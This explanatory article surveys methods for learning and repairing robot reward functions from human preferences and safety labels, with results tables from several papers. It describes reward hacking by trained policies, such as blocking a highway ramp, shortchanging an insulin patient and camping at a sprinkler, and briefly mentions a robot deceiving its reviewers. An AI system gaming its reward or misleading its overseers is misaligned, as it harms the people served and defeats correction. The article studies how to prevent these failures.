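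A robot trained on the exact optimal advantage as if it were a reward still learns the right behaviour. The best total from any situation is 0, and the robot can get it only by choosing the best action at every step. Learning can also be faster, because the penalty comes when the robot makes the mistake rather than when the water lands. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the standard method works well even though it models people's choices poorly.

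However, the network learns only an approximation, and one kind of error can completely change the robot's behaviour. If the reward model adds the same amount to every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise equally, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. In the cup example, a step spent waiting has an advantage of −1. If the error adds 1.5 to every step, each waiting step earns 0.5, so the robot earns more by never delivering the cup. If the error instead subtracts 1.5, even the best action gets a negative reward, and the robot may end an attempt that it should continue.

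Knox and colleagues measured this effect in 1,080 runs on 90 small simulated worlds, with preferences generated by regret. They compared policies trained on the learned function as a reward with policies that took its highest-scoring action at each step. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict the better policy from whether the task should end and whether going in a circle earned a positive total.

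They partly correct this by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps. This gives the reward model a fixed zero point, though some of the bias remains. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing early endings from their simulations, so every run lasted the same time. Engineers can't always do that with a physical robot, whose tasks end at different times.

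A learned advantage may also transfer poorly to a new setting because it depends on what the best action was in the training environment. A true reward describes the goal, so it could still apply if the robot's arm or surroundings changed. Learning the true reward from regret is possible in small worlds, but it requires estimating the best possible behaviour under a reward that keeps changing during training. Knox and colleagues consider this a research challenge for complex tasks.

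### How much reviewer errors matter

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and researchers can't easily measure the effect when they don't know the right answers. Lee and colleagues therefore built B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated teachers that answer according to a known reward. Each teacher except the perfect one has a single flaw or habit.

| Simulated teacher | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher summed reward |
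| Stochastic | Picks at random, with odds set by the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the clips are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the first step in a 50-step clip counts less than 1% as much as the last.

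Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and PEBBLE, which learns from stored experience, on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers. Wrong answers therefore did more harm than missing or tied ones. On the four-legged robot, allowing ties and skipped pairs worked better than forcing a choice every time. An interface that lets reviewers decline to choose is probably better than one that makes them guess.

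The 2017 correction for 10% random error should have suited the Mistake teacher, which errs at that rate. But when Lee and colleagues tried a similar correction on a simulated walker with 500 comparisons, it helped only marginally. Such a correction limits the damage from each wrong answer but can't identify the wrong answers.

These experiments leave out some likely human errors. All six teachers judge clips by the rewards inside them, so none chooses by regret. Their mistakes also don't depend on the robot's behaviour, but a robot that deceives viewers could lead every reviewer to make the same mistake.

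The arm tasks also needed far more answers than the 2017 experiments. Lee and colleagues allowed PEBBLE 10,000 or 20,000 comparisons on them. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours.

### Physical robots and separate criteria

Recent work on physical robots collects more information about each pair. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had reviewers compare whole attempts on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and damage. For a task in which a robot arm put toast on a plate, the reviewers wrote their own criteria. In one attempt, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Reviewers struggle to say which attempt is better overall, but they can easily compare the two on hygiene and plating.

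A single reward model takes the name of a criterion as input and scores the attempt on that criterion. It is built on a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to each criterion separately.

The 2017 method's on-policy trial and error would take too many attempts on a physical arm, so the researchers instead label each recorded attempt with its scores and train the policy to reproduce the robot's actions given those scores. At test time, the operator requests high scores, for example on speed and hygiene. In further rounds, the robot makes new attempts and people compare them.

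The tests used a Franka arm, a common research robot, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The table gives success rates.

| Training method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Also imitate the robot's successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall preference per pair | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
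| Overall preferences on more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Preferences on separate criteria | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Learning from overall preferences did no better on average than imitating successful attempts, and collecting three to six times as many preferences barely helped. Asking about separate criteria roughly doubled the success rate. Each label also took less time to collect, because a reviewer could answer several questions about the same two videos. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers. They used 41 names for their criteria, including synonyms.

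The cube task favours the new method, because the operator can change the target bowl by requesting a different score. Without that task, the method still averaged 0.73, against 0.40 for the best alternative. In a simulated task of rearranging objects, separate criteria scored 0.84 and overall preferences 0.79, a difference well within the margin of error.

Torne and colleagues also found that reviewers' criteria changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first commented on whether it made each fold, and later commented on wrinkles and alignment. A reward function written at the start would probably have missed the later concerns. But someone still has to choose which scores to request from the finished policy.

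### Asking for reasons

Reviewers can also explain their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of paths in a simulated off-road world. Reviewers chose the better path and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the researchers added its output to a written task reward.

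They also tested a regularisation term that penalises large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next. Many different step rewards can fit the same comparisons, and this term favours smaller, smoother ones. The table gives the results at the higher of two weights for the learned reward. Three people judged the resulting paths without knowing which policy produced each one.

| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal safely | Preferred in blind comparisons |
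|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices with regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a lot when the reward model had no regularisation. With regularisation, they did not improve the blind ratings, and they lowered the success rate except at the lower regularisation weight, where it rose slightly. The experiment therefore gives little basis for asking reviewers to do the extra work of giving reasons, at least until researchers have tried simpler ways to stabilise the reward model. Nayak and colleagues describe regularisation without reasons as a strong alternative.

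### When reviewers disagree

All these methods fit one reward model to everyone's answers, which is a problem if people want different things. Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer a hurried delivery of the cup and 40% prefer a careful one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits their answers with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of hurrying. The policy then maximises reward, so the robot hurries every time, just as it would if everyone had agreed.

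Training a separate policy for each person would need many labels per person and leave engineers with many policies to check. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a small number of shared policies instead. They point out that US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons, which would be a heavy burden if every user had a different policy.

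In this method, people label short segments good or bad instead of comparing them. A network first learns general features of the robot's movement from everyone's trajectories, without using the labels. The algorithm then alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their labels and retraining each reward model, mainly on the labels of the people assigned to it. Each group of people assigned to the same reward model gets its own policy.

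Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, who weighted qualities such as stability and energy use differently. Each user labelled only 50 or 100 segments. With error-free labels, dividing users into three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than either a single shared policy or a separate one for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Real people may not divide into groups as neatly as these simulated users, whose preferences come from three weights. The researchers have not yet tested the method with human labels or physical robots.

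## Keeping the designer's reward and learning a correction

Learning a reward from scratch discards what the designer already knew. The cup robot's original reward correctly favours delivering the cup and delivering it sooner, and it is wrong only on the few steps in which water falls on the laptop. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues for keeping such a reward, because a reward that produces very bad behaviour may still need correcting on only a few transitions (single steps, each with the situation it leads to). If so, reviewers should need fewer verdicts to repair the reward than to teach a new one.

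A small example in the same paper shows how many fewer comparisons repair can need. A robot makes one choice among n options, and the written reward ranks a bad option first and the best option second. One comparison that exposes the bad option is enough, because the best option then ranks first. Reviewers who compare random pairs need n/2 comparisons on average to find the bad option, or 50 for 100 options. The researchers designed this example to favour repair, and the advantage depends on the written reward being informative. When they started their method from a random neural network instead, it did not reach good performance.

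### Marking a fault and explaining it

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, a method from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin in which a reviewer points out the fault. The loop starts by training the policy on the designer's reward for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, then pauses. The software runs the half-trained policy and shows the reviewer the ten highest-scoring trajectories. These give a better idea of what the reward encourages, because a half-trained robot does many things by accident.

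The reviewer marks the start and end of any unwanted behaviour and can explain the objection. The explanation may name a feature of the situation, such as the tilt of a cup, or an action, such as a turn of the wrist. It may also give a rule, such as a limit on how many times the robot may change speed.

The software then multiplies the example. It makes 10,000 copies of the marked piece, keeping whatever the explanation named and filling in the rest at random. If the explanation was the cup's tilt, every copy has nearly the same tilt, but the arm's position and speed vary. A neural network trains on these copies, along with unmarked runs of a policy trained only on the original reward. It learns to predict how many times the reviewer has marked a given piece of behaviour, and that prediction becomes a penalty. In effect, the reward at each step is now

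$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, \hat{m}(\text{recent steps})$$

where R_env is the designer's reward, m̂ is the predicted number of marks for the last few steps, and the weight λ sets how much each mark counts. With λ = 0.1, a fault marked in one round costs about 0.1 per step, and a fault marked in three rounds costs about 0.3. The penalty therefore grows for as long as the reviewer keeps objecting.

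A careless explanation could do a lot of harm because the copies repeat it 10,000 times. A reviewer who names only the tilt may teach the network to penalise tilting everywhere, including over a sink where the robot should empty the cup. A rule that mentioned both the tilt and the laptop would avoid this, but the reviewer would have to think of it, which is part of what makes writing a reward difficult.

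Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three simulated tasks, each with a penalty missing from its reward. A program played the reviewer.

| Task | Missing penalty | What the program marked | Explanation | Best λ | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | Turning | Four turns in a row | The turning actions | 0.1 | 3 |
| Drive on a four-lane highway | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Position across the road | 2 | 123.33 |
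| Manage stock for two weeks | Delivery costs | More than five orders in seven days | A rule that counts orders | 0.5 | 4.34 |

On the grid, every step forward carried a penalty of 1 and reaching the goal gave a reward of only 1, so the robot trained on the original reward learned to spin on the spot. After 50 rounds of ITERS, it did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The stock manager reached that standard within 30 rounds. On the highway, the researchers compared lane changes instead of returns, because the different policies had returns too similar to tell them apart. The ITERS policy changed lanes about as often as one trained with the missing penalty.

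The highway needed far more marks because a car can weave through traffic in many ways. Spinning on a grid always looks the same, and the repeated marks there mostly strengthened the penalty.

The weight λ was harder to set. On the grid, values of 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak to correct the behaviour within 50 rounds, but 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues think a strong penalty can discourage good behaviour along with bad, because every action then receives a large penalty. The robot could only turn clockwise, so turning left took three clockwise turns in a row, and the network may have confused these with the four turns that the program marked.

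The best λ varied twentyfold between tasks. Gajcin and colleagues found it by hand, judging each value against a policy trained on the true reward, which a real team would not have. The low counts of marks also exclude the reviewing needed to try several values. The researchers did not compare ITERS with other methods, arguing that earlier ones assumed human feedback would agree with the written reward. They also ran no user study.

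### Learning what is left over

A reviewer can also correct a written reward by comparing clips, without locating or explaining the fault. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, developed this approach for robot manipulation. Their reward for each step is

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

The written reward r⁰ never changes. A neural network learns the residual r′, the correction added to r⁰ to fit the reviewer's choices. The network also receives the value of r⁰ as an input, and its output always lies between −1 and 1. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss for the sum of the two rewards. After each update, the software rescores the replay buffer.

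When Cao and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations and then continued training the same network on preferences, success on a button-pressing task stalled at 20%. The gradient fell almost to zero when training switched from one loss function to the other, so the reward model stopped changing. When they instead froze the reward learned from demonstrations and trained a separate residual on top of it, success reached 100%.

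The starting reward can be a simple distance written by hand, code written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. All three did better than PEBBLE, which learns its whole reward from preferences, on simulated arm tasks that included opening a door and sweeping a puck into a hole. The residual was also necessary. On two of the tasks, policies trained on a starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the residual raised success to 100%.

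A starting reward also reduced the damage from wrong answers. The table gives success rates on a button-pressing task with simulated reviewers who give noisy or mistaken answers, modeled on B-Pref's Stochastic and Mistake teachers.

| Starting reward | Noisy answers | 10% mistaken | 15% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by hand | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
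| Learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The experiments with mistaken answers and those with noisy answers used different base algorithms, so only comparisons within a column are fair. With 10% mistaken answers, adding a hand-written reward raised the success rate from near zero to near 100%. At 15%, no method was reliable.

A poor starting reward can slow learning. For a simulated two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added up points for speed, height and upright posture, so the robot could collect half the maximum by standing still at the right height. The residual had to cancel that incentive before the robot could learn to walk, and training was slower than with a hand-written penalty for leaning over. Cao and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of a hand-written reward. On button-pressing, the robot still reached 100% success, because the network could learn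 that low values of r⁰ indicated good behavior. On unlocking a door, it learned more slowly with the reversed reward than with PEBBLE.

In one experiment, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm trying to open a window. With only 400 comparisons, the residual method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the interface showed the volunteers each clip's total reward to help with hard cases. They often chose the lower-scoring clip when the other looked clumsy, but reviewers of a real robot would not have this number.

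Cao and colleagues also tested policies on a physical Franka arm, after training them in simulation on computed preferences. The starting reward was the distance between the hand and the object. When the task was to pick up a cube and move it to a goal, the residual method succeeded in 85% of physical trials after 600,000 training steps, and PEBBLE succeeded in none. When the task was to push a cube, the residual method succeeded in 70% of trials and PEBBLE in 50% after the same number of steps, rising to 95% and 90% by 800,000 steps. These trials show that the finished policies work on a real arm, but nobody reviewed the physical arm's behaviour to revise its reward.

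*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) extends the idea by removing people from the process. A vision-language model revises the written part of the reward during training and also supplies the preferences used to train the residual.

### Comparing the robot with a reference policy

A starting reward based on distance at least sends the arm toward the object, but the tomato-watering reward keeps the robot at the sprinkler, so comparing the robot's own runs reveals little about the rest of the grid. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, addresses this kind of failure by changing both what reviewers compare and how it learns the correction from their answers.

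The corrected reward is again a sum,

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where s′ is the situation that follows the action and the correction g is a neural network. In each round, the policy trains on the corrected reward. The reviewer then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, an existing policy that may be quite mediocre. For the cup robot, this could be a slow, timid policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. The software fits g to all the comparisons collected so far, and the next round begins.

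Suppose the proxy gives a total of 10 to a hacked run, in which the robot hurries and soaks the laptop, and 4 to a run of the reference policy. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the reviewer will prefer the reference run with probability 1/(1 + e^6), or about 0.0025, but the reviewer does prefer it. A correction of −8 to the hacked run lowers its total to 2 and raises the predicted probability to 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. Other corrections would fit the reviewer's choice equally well.

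| Correction | Hacked run's total | Reference run's total | Predicted preference for the reference run | Squared correction to the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Lower the hacked run by 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Lower one by 4 and raise the other by 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Raise the reference run by 8 | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 64 |

The ordinary preference loss depends only on the difference between the totals, so it cannot choose among the last three rows. Preference-Based Reward Repair adds two terms to it:

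$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along run τ. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy and the reviewer rank the same way, and D⁻ contains the pairs they rank differently.

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The λ₁ term penalizes any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, on the assumption that its rewards there are sound. The λ₂ term applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and it penalizes changes only to the run that the reviewer preferred. In the example, lowering the hacked run's reward by 8 adds nothing to this term, but raising the reference run's reward by 8 adds 64λ₂.

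The λ₂ term also helps identify which steps have the wrong reward. If both runs contain the same grasp, lowering the reward for the grasp changes both totals, and the term penalises the change to the preferred run. Lowering the reward for steps found only in the hacked run, such as those with water falling on the laptop, avoids that penalty. Both weights shrink as pairs accumulate in D⁺, so the network can still learn to raise a reward if enough comparisons support it.

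### Why lowering is safer than raising

Raising the reference run's reward would teach the robot to imitate a mediocre policy. In the tomato world, the reference policy waters only three of the nine plants. When the researchers used the ordinary preference loss alone, the correction gave high reward to the squares that the reference policy visited, so the robot went to those squares and ignored the other plants. Lowering the reward for the sprinkler keeps the proxy's reward for all the plants, so the robot still gains from finding them.

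This reasoning works best when the proxy is overly optimistic, meaning it never gives a transition less reward than the true objective would. Much reward hacking, including the boat-racing case, comes from proxies that give some transitions too much reward.

Overrating behaviour is also more harmful to training than underrating it, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). Under policy-gradient training, bad behaviour that scores below the policy's current average usually becomes less likely whatever its exact score, so underrating it further does little harm. But underrating the best behaviour can do real harm, because the policy may never learn it.

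Their analysis also suggests that a small reduction in the score of bad behaviour may not be enough. Bad behaviour can slow training even when it scores below the best behaviour, if it scores above average and the policy produces it often. For example, if a hacked run's score is cut from 10 to 2, training could still reinforce it in a policy whose average score is 1. Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simplified policy that makes one choice in one situation, and their experiments used language models, so the effect on a robot is uncertain.

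### Tests on four reward-hacking tasks

The researchers tested their method on four simulated tasks in which training on the proxy leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | Imitates real governments' decisions |
| Dose insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
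| Steer self-driving cars at a highway entrance | Rewards average speed | Blocks the ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Water tomatoes on a grid | Gives credit for visiting the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters three of nine plants |

They compared it with five alternatives. One trained on the unrepaired proxy but penalised the policy for deviating from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, and two learned a residual as Cao and colleagues did. In each pair, one method used the same penalty and the other did not.

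After two rounds of corrections, Preference-Based Reward Repair outperformed all five alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. The original results came from three runs per method. With nine runs, it was significantly better than each alternative at some point on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than it once the comparisons began.

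Its performance was also steadier on every task except insulin dosing. With some of the other methods, performance rose and fell as comparisons accumulated, so an engineer who could not measure the true objective would not know when to stop. In the tomato world, learning a reward from scratch still failed after 1,800 comparisons. Runs that visited more plants had always been preferred, so the reward model rewarded the robot for standing on any tomato square. The robot stayed at one plant, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each.

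In further experiments, removing both added loss terms made performance lower and less stable on all four tasks. Removing just one affected performance only on the pandemic and insulin tasks. Adding both terms to the residual methods brought their performance up to that of the full method only on the traffic task, so the comparison with a reference policy also contributes to the full method's performance.

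The reference policy does not have to be good. Results barely changed when the researchers replaced it with a randomly initialised policy, which suggests that its runs help mainly by differing from the hacked behaviour. The proxy does not have to be optimistic either. On the insulin task, it penalised the costly treatment needed to keep the patient healthy. In the tomato world, a proxy that wrongly penalised three of the plants took more comparisons to repair, but the method still succeeded.

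The main weakness of this evidence is that a program gave all the verdicts, as with ITERS. No physical robot took part either. The program chose between complete runs at random, with odds set by their true returns, which avoids the dispute over whether people judge short clips by reward or by regret. It also answered far more questions than most reviewers would. Each round used 361 comparisons on the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 on the insulin task and 6,241 on the pandemic task. At five seconds each, 6,241 answers would take a person nearly nine hours, and complete runs take longer to judge than short clips. Performance dropped when the researchers doubled the noise on the tomato task, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly 75% of the time.

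The head-to-head result with the residual method also needs care because the researchers ran the method with PPO, whereas Cao and colleagues had used an off-policy algorithm. The researchers suspect that the method did well on robot arms because the starting rewards led to progress on the task. The two papers are compatible if a plain residual is enough when the starting reward is roughly right, and a reference policy becomes important when that reward leads to useless behavior.

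### What the theorems cover

The paper proves two kinds of guarantee, and neither fully matches the experiments. One is that cumulative regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Cumulative regret here means the total return lost over all rounds by the tried policies compared with the best policy. Four times as many rounds would therefore double the total loss and halve the average loss per round.

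This bound applies to a variant that stops using the reference policy when another pair of policies would be much more informative. It also assumes the true return is a weighted sum of known features of each run. Finding the most informative pair is intractable for rewards as complex as those in the four main tasks, so the experiments on those tasks always used the reference policy, and the bound does not cover them. The bound only matches, up to a constant, the bound for an earlier method that learns from scratch, so the evidence that repair needs fewer comparisons comes from the experiments.

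The other guarantee does apply to the version that always uses the reference policy. If the best policy under the corrected reward is the same in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof relies on the reviewer having already compared this policy's runs with the reference runs. The policy scores at least as high as the reference policy under the corrected reward, and that reward is consistent with every answer the reviewer gave, so the reviewer must have ranked the two the same way.

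This guarantee holds only if the reviewer compares every possible pair of runs from the two policies and judges them by regret, without errors. The simulated reviewer instead judged a sample of runs by total reward and made random errors. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy, so it ensures almost nothing if that policy is random.

A policy can also satisfy the guarantee without being the best one. In another of the paper's small examples, the repaired policy beats the reference policy, and the proxy already ranks them in that order. A better option exists, but the proxy gives it a lower score. The robot never tries it, so no comparison reveals the mistake.

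## Learning a separate safety cost from safe and unsafe labels

The right weight for a penalty inside the reward function is hard to find. In ITERS, where a reviewer marks faults in the robot's behaviour, the best weight varied twentyfold between tasks. Engineers can avoid choosing a weight by leaving the task reward unchanged, training a separate cost function on reviewers' safe and unsafe labels, and setting a limit on the total cost.

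A limit is also easier to discuss than a weight. Someone who has never seen the reward function can understand "at most one step of spilling per run, on average", but not a spill penalty of 0.3. Because the cost function is separate from the task reward, engineers may also be able to reuse it on another robot.

### A limit in place of a penalty

The range of useful penalty weights can be very narrow. In one test from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe area. With a weight of 1, it earned a lot of reward but incurred a very high cost, while with a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

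Each new requirement makes the search harder. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a search over seven values for each weight, which gave 343 combinations for three requirements. Once the requirements included staying out of lava, most policies either broke that rule or navigated poorly. A fixed weight may also suit only one stage of training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that a policy earns more reward as it learns, so a penalty large enough for a skilled robot can teach one early in training to do nothing except avoid the penalty.

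Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit:

$$\max_\pi J^r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi) \le c_{\max}$$

Here J^r is the policy's average return, J^c is its average total cost, and c_max is the limit. The usual way to enforce the limit is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a penalty weight that adjusts itself. The policy maximises J^r − λJ^c, and after each batch of runs the algorithm updates

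$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J^c(\pi) - c_{\max})\big)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains λ as a price for unsafe behaviour that rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Suppose the cost counts the steps in which water falls on the laptop, and the limit is an average of 1 per run. A hurried run has a return of 0.55 and a cost of 10, while a careful run has a return of 0.37 and a cost of 0. With λ at 0, the robot hurries. If η is 0.001, each update raises λ by 0.009. After three updates λ is 0.027, so the hurried run is worth 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28, and the robot switches to careful runs. The cost is then below the limit, so λ falls by 0.001 per update. After ten more updates λ is 0.017, the hurried run is worth 0.38, and the robot hurries again.

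Real policies change more gradually, but they can swing in the same way. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. Engineers can damp the swings with methods from control theory. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes one such method, though the researchers tested it only in simulation.

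The limit also applies to the average cost across runs, not to each run. A robot that carries the cup carefully nine times and soaks the laptop on the tenth has an average cost of 1, which is within the limit.

### From a segment's label to a cost for each step

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learns the cost function during training. It assumes engineers already know the task reward and the cost limit. In each round, the policy produces a batch of runs, and reviewers watch some of them and label their segments. RLSF then trains a neural network on all the labels so far to classify each state (the robot's situation at one step) as safe or unsafe. Finally, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier updates the policy, using a cost of 1 for each step the network classifies as unsafe and 0 for every other step.

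One unsafe state makes a whole segment unsafe, so a single label may cover hundreds of harmless steps. Working out which steps deserve the blame is called credit assignment. The direct approach starts from the probability that every step in the segment is safe:

$$p(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_{t} p(s_t, a_t)$$

Training would adjust the step probabilities p(s_t, a_t) until these products predicted the reviewers' labels. When the researchers tried this direct approach, multiplying so many probabilities made the gradients quickly vanish or explode. For example, if the network gives each of 100 steps a 0.95 chance of being safe, the product is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The network already predicts an unsafe label with 99.4% confidence, even though it rates each step as probably safe. An unsafe label therefore changes the network very little, because the gradient for each step is only about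 0.006. If each step instead has a 0.99999 chance of being safe, the same label produces a gradient of about 1,000 for each step.

RLSF avoids the problem by changing the loss for unsafe segments. The direct loss uses the probability that at least one step is unsafe, 1 − ∏p. RLSF uses ∏(1 − p), the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per step, so training simply gives each step its segment's label. Most steps in an unsafe segment then have the wrong label, but safe states also appear in safe segments, and truly unsafe states never do. With enough labels, the network's best estimate for a state and action is

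$$p^*(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts are the number of times that state and action appeared in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF treats anything below 0.5 as unsafe. The table gives made-up counts for the cup robot.

| State | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | Estimate | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup level, far from the laptop | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
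| Cup level, next to the laptop | 6 | 8 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| Water falling on the laptop | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is an error. Carrying a level cup past the laptop is safe, but it often comes just before a spill, so it appears in more unsafe segments than safe ones.

### Why the learned cost makes the robot cautious

In this idealised calculation, the only errors are safe states mistaken for unsafe ones. A policy's learned cost is therefore never lower than its true cost, so any policy that keeps the learned cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it. The researchers prove this safety guarantee, but only under conditions that an audit might not meet.

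The method requires correct labels. If water falls on the laptop in three segments and the reviewer misses it in two, the estimate for that state is 0.67, and the network treats it as safe. Such mistakes are plausible, since *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, warns that brief contacts can be hard to see in rendered video. The labels must also cover every state, because the formula gives 0/0 for a state that no reviewer has judged. In practice the neural network still outputs an estimate for such a state, but the estimate may be wrong.

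Excess caution can persist because the robot collects no data in places it avoids. If the network wrongly marks the space beside the laptop as unsafe, the policy stays away, and reviewers see no new runs there that could correct the mistake. Reviewers can object when the robot enters a dangerous state that the network wrongly marked as safe, but by then the damage has happened. The researchers found that policies became overly cautious when training kept only about the last two rounds of labels, probably because the network also forgot what it had learned earlier.

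Shorter segments reduce the bias, but only single-state labels are certain to remove it. Engineers can also compensate by raising the limit, which improved the reward on one simulated task. But the guarantee no longer holds if they raise the limit by more than the bias, which they can't measure in advance.

### Choosing which runs to review

RLSF shows reviewers only the runs that contain at least a set number of novel states. It identifies these states using SimHash, which draws random planes through the state space and converts each state into a short binary code recording which side of each plane it lies on. Similar states usually get the same code, and a state is novel if its code has never appeared in a reviewed run.

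The number of review requests falls as the policy settles into familiar behaviour, so engineers don't need to schedule them. Choosing novel runs for review produced better policies with about 1,950 reviewed runs than choosing runs at random, or those on which the network was least certain, did with 2,000. The network was also less accurate on novel runs, which supports asking about them.

Novelty doesn't reliably indicate danger, though. With too few planes, a cup held over a bare table and a cup held over the laptop could share a code, and a reviewer might never see the laptop case. Using more planes would separate the two cases but would also give the reviewer more runs to check.

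### Results with scripted labels

The researchers tested RLSF on simulated robots and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which trains in the same way but uses the true cost function. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for going around a circle without crossing two boundaries. Walker2d is a two-legged robot with a speed limit. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot must avoid obstacles while it reaches a target or pushes a block to it. "Point" and "Car" are two simple robot bodies.

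| Task | Steps per label | Runs reviewed | Return, known cost | Return, learned cost | Unsafe behaviour, known cost | Unsafe behaviour, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.40% of steps | 1.90% of steps |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% of steps | 0.54% of steps |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% of steps | 0.05% of steps |
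| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 (limit 40) | 35.1 (limit 40) |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 (limit 35) | 30.5 (limit 35) |

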